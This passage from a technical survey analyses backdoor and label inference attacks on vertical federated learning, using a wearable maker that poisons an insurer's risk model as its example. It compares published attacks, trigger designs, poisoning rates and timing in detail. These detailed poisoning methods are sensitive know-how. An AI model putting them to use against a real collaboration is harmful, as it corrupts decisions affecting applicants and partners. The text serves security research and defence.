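The two earlier methods come from *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The attacker uses a small set of labelled examples, along with unlabelled ones, to train its own classifier, which predicts labels from the embeddings its bottom model produces. This classifier stands in for the top model, which the attacker can't see. In the passive method, the attacker follows the protocol during training. In the active method, it raises its own learning rate so that the joint model depends more on its embeddings, which then contain more information about the labels.

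BadVFL (Naseri et al.) uses the same idea. The attacker computes embeddings for its auxiliary data, trains a substitute classifier on them, and applies the classifier to the training samples. The backdoor needs samples from the target class and from a source class, whose members the attacker wants the model to mistake for the target. Naseri and colleagues used small auxiliary sets, with four labelled images per class for CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-100 (40, 40 and 400 images in total) and 100 records for Criteo, an advertising dataset with two classes.

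These examples came from the training datasets, although auxiliary and training data don't overlap in the threat model. Even if the examples were held out, they came from the same source as the rest of the data and were labeled in the same way. For the wearable maker, this would mean having data on a handful of people who resemble the insurer's customers and whom the insurer itself has put into risk classes. Labels from another insurer with different rules would probably work less well.

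The attacker may not need examples of every class. Naseri and colleagues also tested auxiliary data with labels for only seven or four of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The classifier treated everything else as unrecognised.

| Classes with labels | Label inference accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 55% | 85% |
| 4 of 10 | 34% | 84% |

Their explanation is that the attack still works as long as the labelled classes include the source and the target. Elsewhere they conclude that the attack needs a label inference accuracy of about 60%, which is hard to reconcile with an ASR of 84% at an accuracy of 34%. Overall accuracy is probably the wrong measure, because the attacker only needs to be right about the two classes it uses. If unrecognised images count as errors, a classifier that knows four of ten equally common classes can't score above 40%, and 34% is close to that maximum.

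Based on this experiment, BadVFL (Naseri et al.) also belongs lower on the scale than Zhao and colleagues place it. They list it as needing the full label space, but the attack seems to require labels from only two classes, even though the main version uses labels from all of them.

*Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that doesn't need the substitute classifier. The attacker records its embeddings during training and groups them with a standard clustering algorithm, preferably using those from the final epoch. It then averages the embeddings of its auxiliary examples for each class and uses these averages to match clusters to classes. The attacker must know the number of classes and have at least one labelled example of each, so the method assumes knowledge of the full label space even when the auxiliary set is small. Its advantage is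 that the attacker doesn't have to send false embeddings until prediction time. The attacker never trains a hidden rule into the model, so this is a backdoor only in the looser sense.

### Whether bottom models represent the labels

All the methods that use embeddings depend on a well-trained bottom model giving similar embeddings to customers of the same class. Liu, Lou and colleagues show that embeddings cluster by class in four image datasets and argue that training naturally produces these clusters. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) disputes that bottom models represent labels well.

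A bottom model's outputs may not line up with the classes at all, because training optimizes the predictions of the network as a whole. The top model has to separate the classes, but a bottom model only has to pass on the information the top model needs to do so.

As an extreme case, suppose hard exercise is dangerous for people with a heart condition and good for everyone else, and that half of the customers have such a condition, whether or not they exercise. Customers are high risk if they exercise and have a heart condition, or if they neither exercise nor have one. The insurer can predict the risk class perfectly from both partners' data, but the wearable maker can do no better than chance from its own data. Its bottom model can separate people who exercise from people who don't, but each cluster is half low risk and half high risk.

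The gradients don't help here either. Let $a$ be $1$ for customers who exercise and $-1$ for those who don't, let $b$ be $1$ for customers who have a heart condition and $-1$ for those who don't, and let the model's score for "high risk" be $ab$. With $y = 1$ for high risk and $y = 0$ for low risk, the wearable maker receives the gradient $(p - y)\,b$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of high risk. This gradient is negative for everyone who exercises and positive for everyone who doesn't, whatever their risk class. An attacker who compares gradient directions would therefore separate customers who exercise from those who don't and mistake the two groups for risk classes.

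Embedding swapping would fail in the same way. If the known low-risk customer and a high-risk customer both exercise, replacing the high-risk customer's embedding with the low-risk customer's changes nothing, so the method wrongly accepts the high-risk customer.

Real data will rarely be this awkward. Most of these papers test on image datasets cut in half, and half of a photograph of a cat usually still looks like a cat. Data that different companies collect for different purposes could be closer to the heart example, and the attacker has no labels to check whether it is. The results with more parties also suggest that a party infers labels less accurately when its own features are less informative about the class.

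### Whether LFBA needs label information

The disagreement about LFBA is easier to settle if one distinguishes grouping customers by label from knowing which label each group has. Shen and colleagues write that existing attacks assume access to task labels or target-class samples, whereas LFBA requires no additional label information. They observe that the gradients of the attacker's embeddings reflect the labels, and they use these gradients to choose which samples to poison.

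Zhao and colleagues list LFBA among the attacks that need target-class knowledge, but in their experiments they describe it as not assuming perfectly labelled samples.

An attacker can often use gradients to group customers who share a class, so Shen and colleagues are right that it can build a poison set without labels. But it can't learn from the gradients alone whether that class is "low risk", so it may plant a backdoor to a class it can neither choose nor identify. If the wearable maker happened to pick the high-risk cluster, its trigger would get applicants rejected.

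Most papers assume the attacker has chosen the target class in advance, and for that attacker the description by Zhao and colleagues therefore fits better. "Label-free" accurately describes how LFBA builds its poison set, but the attacker would still need at least one outside fact, before or after training, to use the result.

### Could the wearable maker get a labelled example?

Attack papers tend to justify their auxiliary data in a sentence or two. Naseri and colleagues call the assumption realistic because the attacker can get additional images with the same labels. This is true of photographs, which anyone can label by looking at them. But a risk class is the insurer's own judgement, so the wearable maker can't tell from an activity record how the insurer would classify that person, however many records it has.

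Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that parties in vertical federated learning work towards a shared training objective and typically share a few examples of the training data beforehand. They add that attackers might also buy labelled data or find it in public sources. They cite earlier attack papers that make the same assumption, which shows that it is common in research but not that it is common in business.

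Partners can also share examples without sharing labels. Before a joint project, they may well exchange some sample records to check formats and match IDs. The insurer has no technical reason to include its labels in those records, since the labels never pass through the wearable maker's systems. It also adopted this method to protect them.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a passive party is unlikely to know even how many classes there are, let alone what they mean, because the active party has no obligation to reveal anything about the task.

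That seems too strict for the insurer's case. The wearable maker has a contract with an insurer and gets a request for activity data whenever somebody applies for a policy, so it could easily guess that the model estimates health risks. The guess might be slightly off, because the insurer could also be predicting fraud or which customers will soon cancel, but the contract or the negotiations might rule these out.

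Knowing the task doesn't tell the maker how many classes there are or which class any given customer is in. Its own staff are an obvious source of this information. Some employees probably wear the company's device and have a policy with the insurer, so they are in the training data, and they know what they pay. If the premium follows the risk class closely, an employee with a cheap policy is a labelled low-risk sample. If the labels are based on later claims instead, the premium is only a clue to the label.

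The maker could also do without employees. If 80% of the insurer's past customers are low risk, it could pick a customer at random, treat them as a known low-risk sample, and be right four times out of five. It only has to know that low risk is the most common class, which most people would guess about an insurer's customers. Knowing which class is common can also replace individual labels after clustering. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack on tree-based models in which the attacker can assign labels to its clusters if it has either the label distribution or a single labelled sample in a cluster. *LEA* (2026) lists the label distribution as the prior knowledge used by one gradient-based attack.

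This shortcut works only for a class that stands out by its size. If medium-risk and high-risk customers each make up 10% of the total, the attacker can't tell them apart by frequency, and a customer picked at random has only a 10% chance of being high-risk. Many attackers would want the common class anyway, because it is often the favourable one, such as an approved loan, a legitimate transaction or a cheap insurance policy.

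Other collaborations fit the stricter view much better. A bank might sort its clients into internal segments numbered 1 to 6. A shop that supplies purchase records for a model that predicts these segments has no easy way to find out what segment 4 means or who belongs to it, and it probably wouldn't know which segment is worth targeting.

A threat model can reasonably grant the attacker a rough idea of the task, plus one or a few probable labels for a common target class, if it specifies where those labels come from. Assuming the attacker has labelled examples of every class needs a stronger justification, such as an earlier project between the same partners. A researcher who calls an attack practical should have to show where the labels come from. An insurer planning its defences can't check what its partner knows, so it would do better to overestimate that knowledge.

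### Planting the backdoor first and naming the class later

Zhao and colleagues propose a route for an attacker that has no labels at all. Applied to the wearable maker, it goes like this.

1. The maker sorts the training customers into clusters that it hopes correspond to classes.
2. It gives each cluster a pseudo-label, such as "cluster 1", and a trigger of its own.
3. It plants all the triggers during training.
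4. After deployment, it sends each trigger for some applicants and observes what happens to them. If trigger 2 leads to cheap policies, cluster 2 was the low-risk class.

The attacker doesn't have to know anything about the task until step 4. By then, training is over and the attacker can get the missing information by observing the insurer's decisions.

The attack relies on the clusters matching the classes, and the heart example shows that they might not. The attacker also has to choose the number of clusters without knowing the number of classes. Choosing too many is probably safer than choosing too few. If there are three classes and six clusters, several triggers will lead to the same class, which only wastes effort. With two clusters, at least one must mix classes, and its trigger may not work.

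The network also has to learn several hidden rules at once, and Zhao and colleagues point out that triggers can interfere with one another. The attacker must either divide the poisoned samples among the triggers or poison more customers in total, which raises the risk of discovery.

Finally, the attacker must see the outcomes of some applications, and whether it can depends on the business. It must also choose the right applicants for its tests. Suppose trigger 2 has no effect. If 80% of applicants are low risk, five chosen at random will all get low-risk offers about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and the maker might conclude that it has found its trigger. Tests on applicants who would otherwise be high risk are far more informative, since even a single low-risk offer to one of them would be surprising. But the maker needs some idea of who is high risk to run these tests, so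 a little task knowledge is useful even here.

The proposal is more a research direction than a finished attack. Zhao and colleagues say they do not aim to present a new practical attack, and Naseri and colleagues had earlier left clustering embeddings without auxiliary data to future work. So far, the proposal shows only that an attacker without labels can't be ruled out in principle.

### How accurate the labels have to be

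An attacker can get some labels wrong and still succeed. Xuan et al. report that BadVFL also poisoned a few dogs when the target class was cats, and that such mistakes had little influence on the attack. But each wrongly chosen sample trains the network to associate the trigger with a different label. With two classes, if 60% of the poisoned customers are low risk and 40% are high risk, the trigger alone favors "low risk" by only 60 to 40, and another party's data could easily outweigh it. With ten classes, the same 40% of errors may be spread over nine wrong labels, none of which competes seriously with the target.

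To test the effect of label quality, Zhao and colleagues ran LFBA with labels whose accuracy they controlled and measured the ASR at each accuracy level. They also measured how good LFBA's own inferred labels were on the same datasets.

On Vehicle, a tabular dataset with three classes, lowering label quality by only 20% could reduce the ASR by more than 25%. LFBA's own inference worked well on this dataset, so it could supply the labels the attack needed. The inference did badly on PTB-XL (five classes, three parties) and on Satellite, an image dataset (four classes, sixteen parties). An attacker without labels of its own could not tell whether the inference had worked well or badly.

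On Satellite, LFBA failed completely even when Zhao and colleagues gave it the true labels, removing the need to infer them. They leave the cause open. One possible reason is that the attacker, as one of sixteen parties, supplies only a sixteenth of the top model's input. Another is that the network does not learn to use the trigger because the ordinary features already predict the label, a difficulty that Shen and colleagues describe and try to overcome by swapping samples. Better label inference would not solve either problem.

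## What a passive party controls and how it can implant a backdoor

The wearable maker runs its bottom model on its own computers, where the insurer can't inspect it. Once the maker has a list of customers it believes to be low risk, it can tie a trigger to the low-risk class in several ways, which differ in what the maker has to change.

### What the wearable maker can and cannot change

| Control | What the maker can do with it |
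|---|---|
| Features | alter any customer's activity data, in training and at prediction |
| Embeddings | send any vector of the agreed length in place of its bottom model's output |
| Returned gradients | scale, replace or ignore them when it updates its bottom model |
| Local learning rate | train its bottom model faster or slower than agreed |
| Choice of samples | decide which customers to tamper with, and in which epochs |

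The maker can't change the labels, the loss function, the top model or the way the insurer combines the embeddings. The insurer also picks the customers in each batch, so the maker has to wait for a given customer to appear in one. The maker has no access to the healthcare centre's data, bottom model or embeddings, or to the traffic between the centre and the insurer.

Papers differ in how many of these controls they give the attacker. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020) lets the attacker control its whole training procedure and change whatever it sends. Naseri and colleagues describe an attacker that manipulates its own features but must train under the server's loss function.

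All five controls affect the insurer's top model only through the embeddings that the maker sends. Altered features, replaced gradients and a higher learning rate all work by changing those embeddings. An attacker who can send any vector can therefore do everything that a feature-only attacker can, since it can compute the embedding of an altered record and send that. A feature-only attacker can't necessarily send every vector, because there may be some that the bottom model doesn't produce for any record.

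Whether full control of the embeddings is a realistic assumption depends on the attacker. A dishonest company that runs its own software has that control. An intruder who can only edit the company's activity database controls only the features. The company itself would also control only its features if the parties ran their bottom models in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose code the machine's owner can't alter. Bai and colleagues mention such environments, which need special hardware, as one way to secure split learning, and leave attacks on them to future work.

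The learning rate is a weaker control than the others. The insurer may assign one, but it can hardly check whether the maker follows it. In VILLAIN, the attacker raises its learning rate during ordinary training so that its embeddings have more influence on the final classification, then lowers it for the attack. Bai and colleagues found that this changed the attack success rate, but that raising an already high learning rate might have no effect.

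### Why the trigger has to go on customers of the target class

The linear top model shows how a trigger becomes tied to a class. The class scores are $z = \sum_k W_k e_k + b$, and party 1 is the wearable maker. When the insurer trains on one customer, it updates the weights for the maker's embedding by

$$W_1 \leftarrow W_1 + \eta\,(y - p)\,e_1^{\top} ,$$

where $y$ is the true label, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $\eta$ the insurer's learning rate.

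Suppose the maker adds a fixed trigger $\delta$ to the embeddings of some customers, and that ordinary embeddings contain nothing of this pattern (they are at right angles to it). The trigger adds $W_1 \delta$ to the class scores. Training on untriggered customers leaves this quantity alone, while each triggered customer changes it by $\eta \lVert\delta\rVert^2 (y - p)$. If $P$ is the set of all training steps on triggered customers, the total change is

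$$\Delta (W_1 \delta) = \eta\, \lVert \delta \rVert^2 \sum_{i \in P} (y_i - p_i) .$$

The maker chooses the trigger and the customers who carry it, but the insurer always supplies $y_i$. If the maker puts the trigger on random customers, a well-calibrated model's average prediction for them is about equal to their average label, so the terms cancel. If the maker puts it on high-risk customers, each one raises the trigger's score for "high" and lowers its score for "low". Only low-risk customers raise its score for "low".

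This is the clean-label constraint. An attacker who could falsify labels would set $y_i$ to "low" for everyone who carries the trigger and wouldn't need to know their true classes. Bai and colleagues describe a trigger on a sample of another class as useless in a clean-label attack. In the linear model, it works against the attack because it trains the network on the wrong association.

Correct labels alone don't ensure that the network learns the trigger. If the model already gives a low-risk customer a 95% probability of being low risk, the term $y - p$ for that class is only 0.05, and the network learns very little about the trigger from that sample. If the model gives the customer only a 10% probability, the term is 0.9, 18 times as large. The network therefore learns the trigger mostly from samples that it would otherwise get wrong, and a well-trained network gets few of its training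 samples wrong.

The sum is exact only when the top model is linear and the trigger doesn't overlap with ordinary embeddings. A deeper network can respond to a trigger in more complicated ways, but its loss still compares every prediction with the true label.

### Planting a new pattern on target-class samples

The most direct method is to replace the embeddings of some target-class samples with a trigger. *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack, which the benchmark literature calls BackSplitVFL. It involves two parties, a host with the labels and some features, and a malicious client. During training, the client replaces its embeddings for a very small number of target-class samples with one specially constructed vector. At prediction time, it sends the same vector for any sample it wants the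 host to misclassify, whatever the host's own embedding is.

On four datasets, the attack succeeded up to 94% of the time with a negligible effect on accuracy. Replacing the embedding probably makes the trigger easier to learn, because it removes the client's ordinary evidence about the sample. The model is then less sure of the class, so the term $y - p$ is larger.

Bai and colleagues argue that a server can easily detect a fixed pattern that overwrites part of the embedding. VILLAIN therefore adds its trigger to the true embedding. The trigger alternates two positive shifts with two negative ones and covers the positions that vary most from sample to sample. By default, each shift is 0.4 times the average standard deviation of these positions, so no single shifted value is unusual. The attacker can measure this variation on its own embeddings without knowing anything about the top model.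 During training, the attacker also varies the trigger's size and leaves out random parts of it so that the network doesn't memorise one exact vector.

With 1% of the training samples poisoned, VILLAIN's attack success rate was between 92.79% and 100% on six datasets, four of images and two of financial records. The attack still worked with 0.5% poisoned. The paper reports a loss of less than one percentage point in main-task accuracy, but its figures for CIFAR-10 show a drop from 79.26% to 77.74%.

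Much of this success comes from the trigger's design. When Bai and colleagues combined their label inference with a conventional trigger, a fixed pattern of five numbers that overwrites part of the embedding, the ASR fell from 98.68% to 23.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.79% to 32.39% on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs. It stayed at 96.53% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. An additive trigger still reached 78.99% on CIFAR-10 when the images were chosen by a weaker inference method that was right about 68% of the time. The conventional trigger also lacked the random variation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from adding the trigger instead of overwriting and how much came from varying it.

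BadVFL (Xuan et al.) adds a trigger to the attacker's features, typically a small white square in the middle of its image or an extra word in its half of a film review. Before adding the trigger, the attacker replaces the features of each chosen target-class sample with those of a random sample from the same batch. Xuan and colleagues explain that the top model could otherwise learn the class from the ordinary features instead of the trigger.

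Using the numbers above, suppose the maker has found a low-risk customer to whom the model gives a 95% probability of low risk. The maker submits a high-risk customer's activity record, plus the trigger, under the low-risk customer's ID. If the prediction for "low" falls to 10%, the insurer's label is still "low", and the trigger gains 18 times as much from that sample as it would with the customer's real record. An attacker with access to the labels could get much the same pairing by giving a high-risk record a false "low" label, whereas the maker falsifies the record and leaves the label true.

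The swap made a large difference in practice, at a poisoning rate of 1%:

| Dataset | ASR without swapping | ASR with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46% | 95% |
| ImageNet | 44% | 93% |
| Breast tissue images | 88% | 99% |
| Film reviews | 63% | 99% |

The swap alone changed main-task accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on three of the datasets and raised it from 87.82% to 89.52% on the tissue images. Compared with honest training, the whole attack lowered accuracy by 0.27 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.38 on the tissue images. Poisoning more samples didn't always raise the ASR, which fell on ImageNet once the poisoning rate exceeded 3%. Xuan and colleagues attribute this drop to the top model relying more on the other party's data as the attacker uploads more false features.

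That explanation also suggests that the swap works less well when there are many parties, because it changes only the maker's own record. The healthcare centre still reports the true medical data of a low-risk customer. If the model can predict "low" from the other parties' data alone, a false activity record will hardly lower the model's confidence.

### Making triggered samples resemble the target class

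Two other attacks exploit the link that the top model learns during honest training between certain embeddings and low-risk customers. If the bottom model gives triggered inputs similar embeddings, the top model will classify those inputs as low risk too.

In the gradient-replacement attack of Liu, Yi and Chen, the attacker knows one sample of the target class. Each time that sample appears in training, the attacker records the returned gradient, which points its bottom model towards the target class. For every sample that contains the trigger, the attacker discards the real gradient and updates its bottom model with the recorded one, multiplied by 10. The bottom model gradually learns to associate the trigger with the target class. The triggered samples can belong to any class, since the attacker never uses their labels.

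In the simplest version, the active party adds up the parties' class scores and has no trainable top model. An attacker who can send arbitrary values doesn't need gradient replacement here, because it can send a large score for the target class. Training the bottom model is useful mainly when the trigger occurs in the data. In one experiment, the attacker held text features and used one as the trigger, so any sample with that feature would activate the backdoor without further action by the attacker.

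A trainable top model makes the attack harder because it is trained on the manipulated embeddings together with the true labels and learns to correct for the manipulation. To prevent this, the attacker sends random vectors for all triggered samples during training and sends the manipulated embeddings only at prediction time. The random numbers had a variance of one millionth, so the active party received values close to zero for those samples.

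Liu, Yi and Chen tested this with a top model that had one hidden layer of 32 nodes. The attack failed on MNIST, where 600 of the 60,000 training images carried the trigger. It succeeded on NUS-WIDE, a collection of images with text tags, where 152 of the 60,000 training samples (about 0.25%) had the trigger feature and only three of those belonged to the target class, "buildings".

Xuan and colleagues later tested gradient replacement in their own two-party setting with 1% of the samples poisoned. Its ASR was 44.07% on CIFAR-10, 19.21% on ImageNet, 98.93% on the tissue images and 51.98% on film reviews. The film review result may be no better than chance, since a trigger that does nothing can score 50% on a two-class task. Main-task accuracy dropped by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and over 6 on ImageNet, which they attributed to the random vectors. They found that the result depended strongly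 on which target sample the attacker knew.

BadVFL (Naseri et al.) makes triggered samples resemble the target class by training for this directly. For its source class $s$ and target class $t$, the attacker looks for a bottom model that minimises

$$\sum_i \big\lVert f_1(x_i^{s} + \tau) - f_1(x_i^{t}) \big\rVert^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad \lVert \tau \rVert \le \epsilon ,$$

where $x_i^s$ and $x_i^t$ are the attacker's features for samples of the two classes, $\tau$ is the trigger and $\epsilon$ limits its size. A small sum means that source samples with the trigger have nearly the same embeddings as ordinary target samples.

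The paper is inconsistent about which training samples the attacker then alters. In its general description the attacker replaces samples of the source class, but in its step-by-step version the attacker replaces samples of the target class. The step-by-step version fits the clean-label constraint much better. Under that version, the wearable maker would alter the records of some low-risk customers until their embeddings look like those of high-risk customers with the trigger. The insurer labels these customers "low", so the top model learns that such embeddings mean low risk. If the maker altered the records of high-risk customers instead, the top model would be trained on the trigger together with the label "high" and learn to correct for it, as in gradient replacement without the random vectors.

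Naseri and colleagues tested four poisoning budgets on CIFAR-10, where the model's accuracy without an attack was 81%.

| Poisoning budget | ASR | MTA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 81% |
| 5% | 72% | 80% |
| 10% | 85% | 77% |
| 50% | 93% | 70% |

These budgets look much larger than the 1% in other papers, possibly because they are percentages of a different total. In the step-by-step version, the attacker replaces that percentage of the *target class*. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a 10% budget would be 1% of all training images. On that reading, the 85% is the figure to compare with the results of VILLAIN and BadVFL (Xuan et al.).

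Accuracy falls at high budgets because the method deliberately makes two classes hard to tell apart. The attack works better when those classes are already similar. With a 5% budget, the ASR was 72% for a randomly chosen pair (airplanes misclassified as cars) and 84% for the pair with the closest embeddings (dogs misclassified as cats). Real attackers might not be able to choose the easiest pair. The wearable maker, for example, wants high-risk applicants to be classified as low risk, and these are probably the two classes furthest apart.

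### How the methods compare

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Labels it needs | Poisoning rate | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient replacement (Liu, Yi and Chen) | its own updates, and its embeddings if the top model is trainable | one target sample | 0.25% to 1% | 19% to 99% in the tests by Xuan and colleagues |
| BackSplitVFL (He and colleagues) | embeddings | several target samples | "very small number" of samples | up to 94% |
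| VILLAIN (Bai and colleagues) | embeddings, learning rate | one target sample | 1% | 93% to 100% |
| BadVFL (Naseri et al.) | features, bottom model | labelled examples of every class in the main experiments | budgets of 1% to 50% | 47% to 93% |
| BadVFL (Xuan et al.) | features | one target sample | 1% | 93% to 99% |

The table is a poor basis for ranking the attacks, because each paper used its own networks and, for the most part, its own datasets. The attacks also differ in scope, since Naseri and colleagues train a trigger for samples of one source class, whereas the vector of He and colleagues should work on any sample. The comparison between gradient replacement and BadVFL (Xuan et al.) is more informative because both were run in the same setting, though it comes from a paper that proposed one of the two attacks. Zhao and colleagues have since run nine attacks under common conditions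 and found many of them much less successful.

The last column also gives little information about how hard an attack is to notice. A vector that forces a prediction of "low risk" may look very different from an ordinary embedding.

### Triggers in the features or in the embedding

An attacker who controls its embeddings can still choose to put the trigger in its features. If the trigger is $\tau$, the embedding then shifts by

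$$d(x) = f_1(x + \tau) - f_1(x) ,$$

which depends on the customer's record as well as the trigger. The bottom model might respond strongly to the trigger in one record and hardly at all in another. A trigger added to the embedding shifts every customer by the same amount.

Zhao and colleagues compared embedding triggers with feature triggers on Satellite, a dataset the benchmark normally divides among sixteen parties. Attacks with embedding triggers did consistently better, both with two parties, where the attacker supplied 50% of the top model's input, and with sixteen, where it supplied 6.25%. They suggest that a feature trigger's signal weakens as it passes through the bottom model.

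This is plausible, but the attacks with feature triggers (including both BadVFLs) and those with embedding triggers (including VILLAIN and BackSplitVFL) also differ in how they find target-class samples and what they do to them. The location of the trigger may therefore not account for the whole gap.

In a cleaner test, Bai and colleagues moved VILLAIN's trigger to the input features and kept the rest of the attack the same. In the two-party setting, the feature trigger worked about as well as the original. With a trigger of size 3, the ASR was above 98% on five of the six datasets, and on the two financial datasets even size 1 was enough. ImageNette needed a much larger trigger: the ASR was 41.69% at size 14 and 98.66% at size 42. So feature triggers don't have to be weak, at least when the attacker supplies half of the input and can make the trigger large enough.

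The trigger's position within the features also affects how well the attack works. BadVFL (Naseri et al.) places the trigger where a saliency map shows that changing the image would affect the loss most. On CIFAR-10 this gave an ASR of 85%, compared with 62% for a random position. The attacker computes the map from its substitute classifier, so this improvement depends on the auxiliary data. Xuan and colleagues did not use a map, but found that a square in the centre of the image worked significantly better than one in a corner. They suggest that the centre contributes more to the classification and that the square hides what was there.

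Tabular data has no centre, but the wearable maker could choose a measurement it expects to matter, such as resting heart rate. On the advertising dataset Criteo, Naseri and colleagues had the attacker set half of its numerical features to a value outside their usual range. Anyone who looked at the records would easily notice this, but the insurer never receives them.

### How the attacker's share of the input limits the attack

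Suppose the model would assign an applicant to class $c$, and the maker wants class $t$. The margin $z_t - z_c$ is negative, and the attack has to make it positive. If the maker shifts its embedding by $d$, a linear top model changes the margin by

$$(w_t - w_c) \cdot d ,$$

where $w_t$ and $w_c$ are the rows of $W_1$ for the two classes. A larger shift has a proportionally larger effect. In line with this, Bai and colleagues found that larger triggers raised the ASR, especially on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. A larger shift also makes the embedding more conspicuous.

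How much of the shift reaches the top model depends on how the insurer combines the embeddings. If it averages the embeddings of $K$ parties, each shift counts for only $d/K$, and the margin changes by

$$\frac{(w_t - w_c) \cdot d}{K} .$$

Say the margin is $-3$ without the trigger and $(w_t - w_c) \cdot d$ is 8.

| | 2 parties | 16 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the margin | $8/2 = 4$ | $8/16 = 0.5$ |
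| Margin with the trigger | $+1$ | $-2.5$ |
| Prediction | target class | unchanged |
| Value of $(w_t - w_c) \cdot d$ needed for success | more than 6 | more than 48 |

With sixteen parties, the same trigger has an eighth of the effect it has with two, and the attacker would need a shift eight times as large in the same direction to make up for it. Adding the embeddings instead of averaging them doesn't help the attacker, because its shift and every honest party's contribution then both count in full.

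If the insurer takes the largest value in each position, the party that sends the largest number determines that position no matter how many other parties there are, so its influence is not diluted. Likewise, taking the smallest value lets the party that sends the smallest number determine the position.

Split vertical federated learning systems usually concatenate the embeddings, which gives each party its own weights and involves no division by $K$. In principle, the top model could learn to give the trigger enough weight to outweigh the inputs of any number of honest parties. How much the number of parties matters is therefore an empirical question.

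Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN with five ways of combining the embeddings: joining them, adding them, averaging them, and taking the largest or smallest value. Across six datasets, the ASR was above 90% in 27 of the 30 combinations. The lowest ASR was 70.68%, for averaging on a dataset of bank customers. But these tests had only two parties, so averaging could at most halve the trigger.

They varied the number of parties separately, with the embeddings joined end to end and the data divided equally:

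| Parties | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | ImageNette | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 99.55% | 92.79% | 100% |
| 4 | 98.57% | 84.98% | 80.64% | 100% |
| 8 | 65.59% | 59.12% | 62.19% | 94.86% |
| 16 | 23.57% | 37.32% | 36.89% | 87.16% |

In Bai and colleagues' experiments with eight parties, the attack's success rate stayed high on MNIST but fell to around 60% on the other three image datasets. They nevertheless conclude that it stays high with up to eight parties. With sixteen parties, the attack was mostly ineffective on CIFAR-10. For comparison, a trigger that they planted in the two-party setting on images with mostly wrong labels had a success rate of 16.93%.

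The decline may be due to the attacker's smaller share of the input, but its label inference also gets worse. The CIFAR-10 experiments roughly separate the two effects. With sixteen parties, about 65% of the images that VILLAIN picked out belonged to the target class, and the ASR was 23.57%. With two parties and the weaker inference method, about 68% did, and an additive trigger reached an ASR of 78.99%. Label errors of this size therefore seem to lower the ASR by about 20 percentage points, and something else accounts for most of the remaining 55. The attacker's smaller share is the obvious candidate, though the wrongly chosen images may also have differed between the two experiments.

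The decline was slower on tabular data. With six parties, the ASR was 76.91% on the bank-customer dataset and 66.17% on the other financial dataset. Bai and colleagues also generated an artificial dataset with 1,024 features so that they could divide tabular data among more parties. The ASR on that dataset was still 69.17% with sixteen parties.

Zhao and colleagues also found on Satellite that the number of parties strongly affects the ASR. They compared the extremes of two and sixteen parties, but real collaborations would mostly be near the lower end. Naseri and colleagues note that vertical federated learning typically involves only a few participants and that two seems to be the most common number. The insurer's top model receives two or three embeddings, depending on whether the insurer contributes its own features. The number of parties is therefore in the range where the wearable maker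 could use the published attacks most effectively.

However, the number of parties is only a rough measure of each party's influence. These experiments divide the features equally, but the wearable maker's data may be much less useful for predicting risk than the medical records. If the embeddings are joined end to end, the maker could still be an effective attacker. The top model will give little weight to the maker's ordinary embeddings, but in the linear model the weight of the trigger grows with every poisoned sample, however uninformative the rest of the embedding is. Poor data would hinder the maker more at the earlier stage, when it has to work out which customers are low risk.

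## When the attacker has to act

The insurer sets most of the attack's timetable. The wearable maker has to work out which customers are low risk before it can tamper with their records, and finish tampering before the insurer stops training. After that, the maker can use its trigger only while it supplies embeddings.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the negotiations cover the optimisation strategy as well as the networks, so the maker may know something about the training run before it begins. The networks cannot yet predict risk when training starts, so the signals the maker receives in the first epochs differ from those near the end. Once the insurer deploys the model, the maker can no longer change it but can still choose what to send for every applicant.

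Published attacks differ in what the attacker must do at each stage. Two of them require no tampering with training: the embedding replacement of Liu, Lou and colleagues and the dominating inputs that Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) describe in *ADI*.

| Attack | Before training | First part of training | Rest of training | At prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | know one target sample | train at a raised learning rate for several epochs | swap embeddings to find target samples, then poison them | add the trigger to the embedding |
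| BadVFL (Xuan et al.) | know one target sample | submit its features under other IDs and compare gradients | alter the target samples found | add the trigger to the features |
| BadVFL (Naseri et al.) | collect labelled examples | follow the protocol until embeddings reveal the labels | alter target-class records | add the trigger to the features |
| LFBA | nothing, according to its authors | group samples by gradient | poison one group | add the trigger to the features |
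| BackSplitVFL | know several target samples | replace their embeddings | the same | send the same vector |
| Embedding replacement | know one sample of each class | follow the protocol | follow the protocol and record embeddings | replace the embedding |
| Dominating inputs | nothing | follow the protocol | follow the protocol | search for an overriding input, then send it |

VILLAIN probably fits into a fairly short training run. Bai and colleagues needed from two epochs of poisoning (on CINIC-10) to nine (on a credit dataset) to establish a stable backdoor, with CIFAR-10 taking five. The attacker may not need long to find target samples either. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, an epoch has about 391 batches, and the attacker tests 14 images in each, or nearly 5,500 per epoch. Even if it chose them at random, about 550 would belong to the target class, and it needs 500 for a poisoning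 rate of 1%. With several epochs of waiting at the start and one to record ordinary gradients, the whole attack might take a dozen epochs, provided the test correctly identifies most of the target images it is applied to.

### Time spent on labels is lost to poisoning

BadVFL (Naseri et al.) needs much longer because it infers labels from embeddings, which are of little use until the bottom model has learned something. Naseri and colleagues trained for 100 rounds in every run and varied the round at which the attacker switched from inferring labels to poisoning. The poisoning budget was 10%, and the attacker chose its source and target classes at random. The table gives the ASR at the end of training.

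| Round of the switch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 43% | 31% | 35% | 31% |
| 30 | 73% | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| 40 | 75% | 52% | 56% | 45% |
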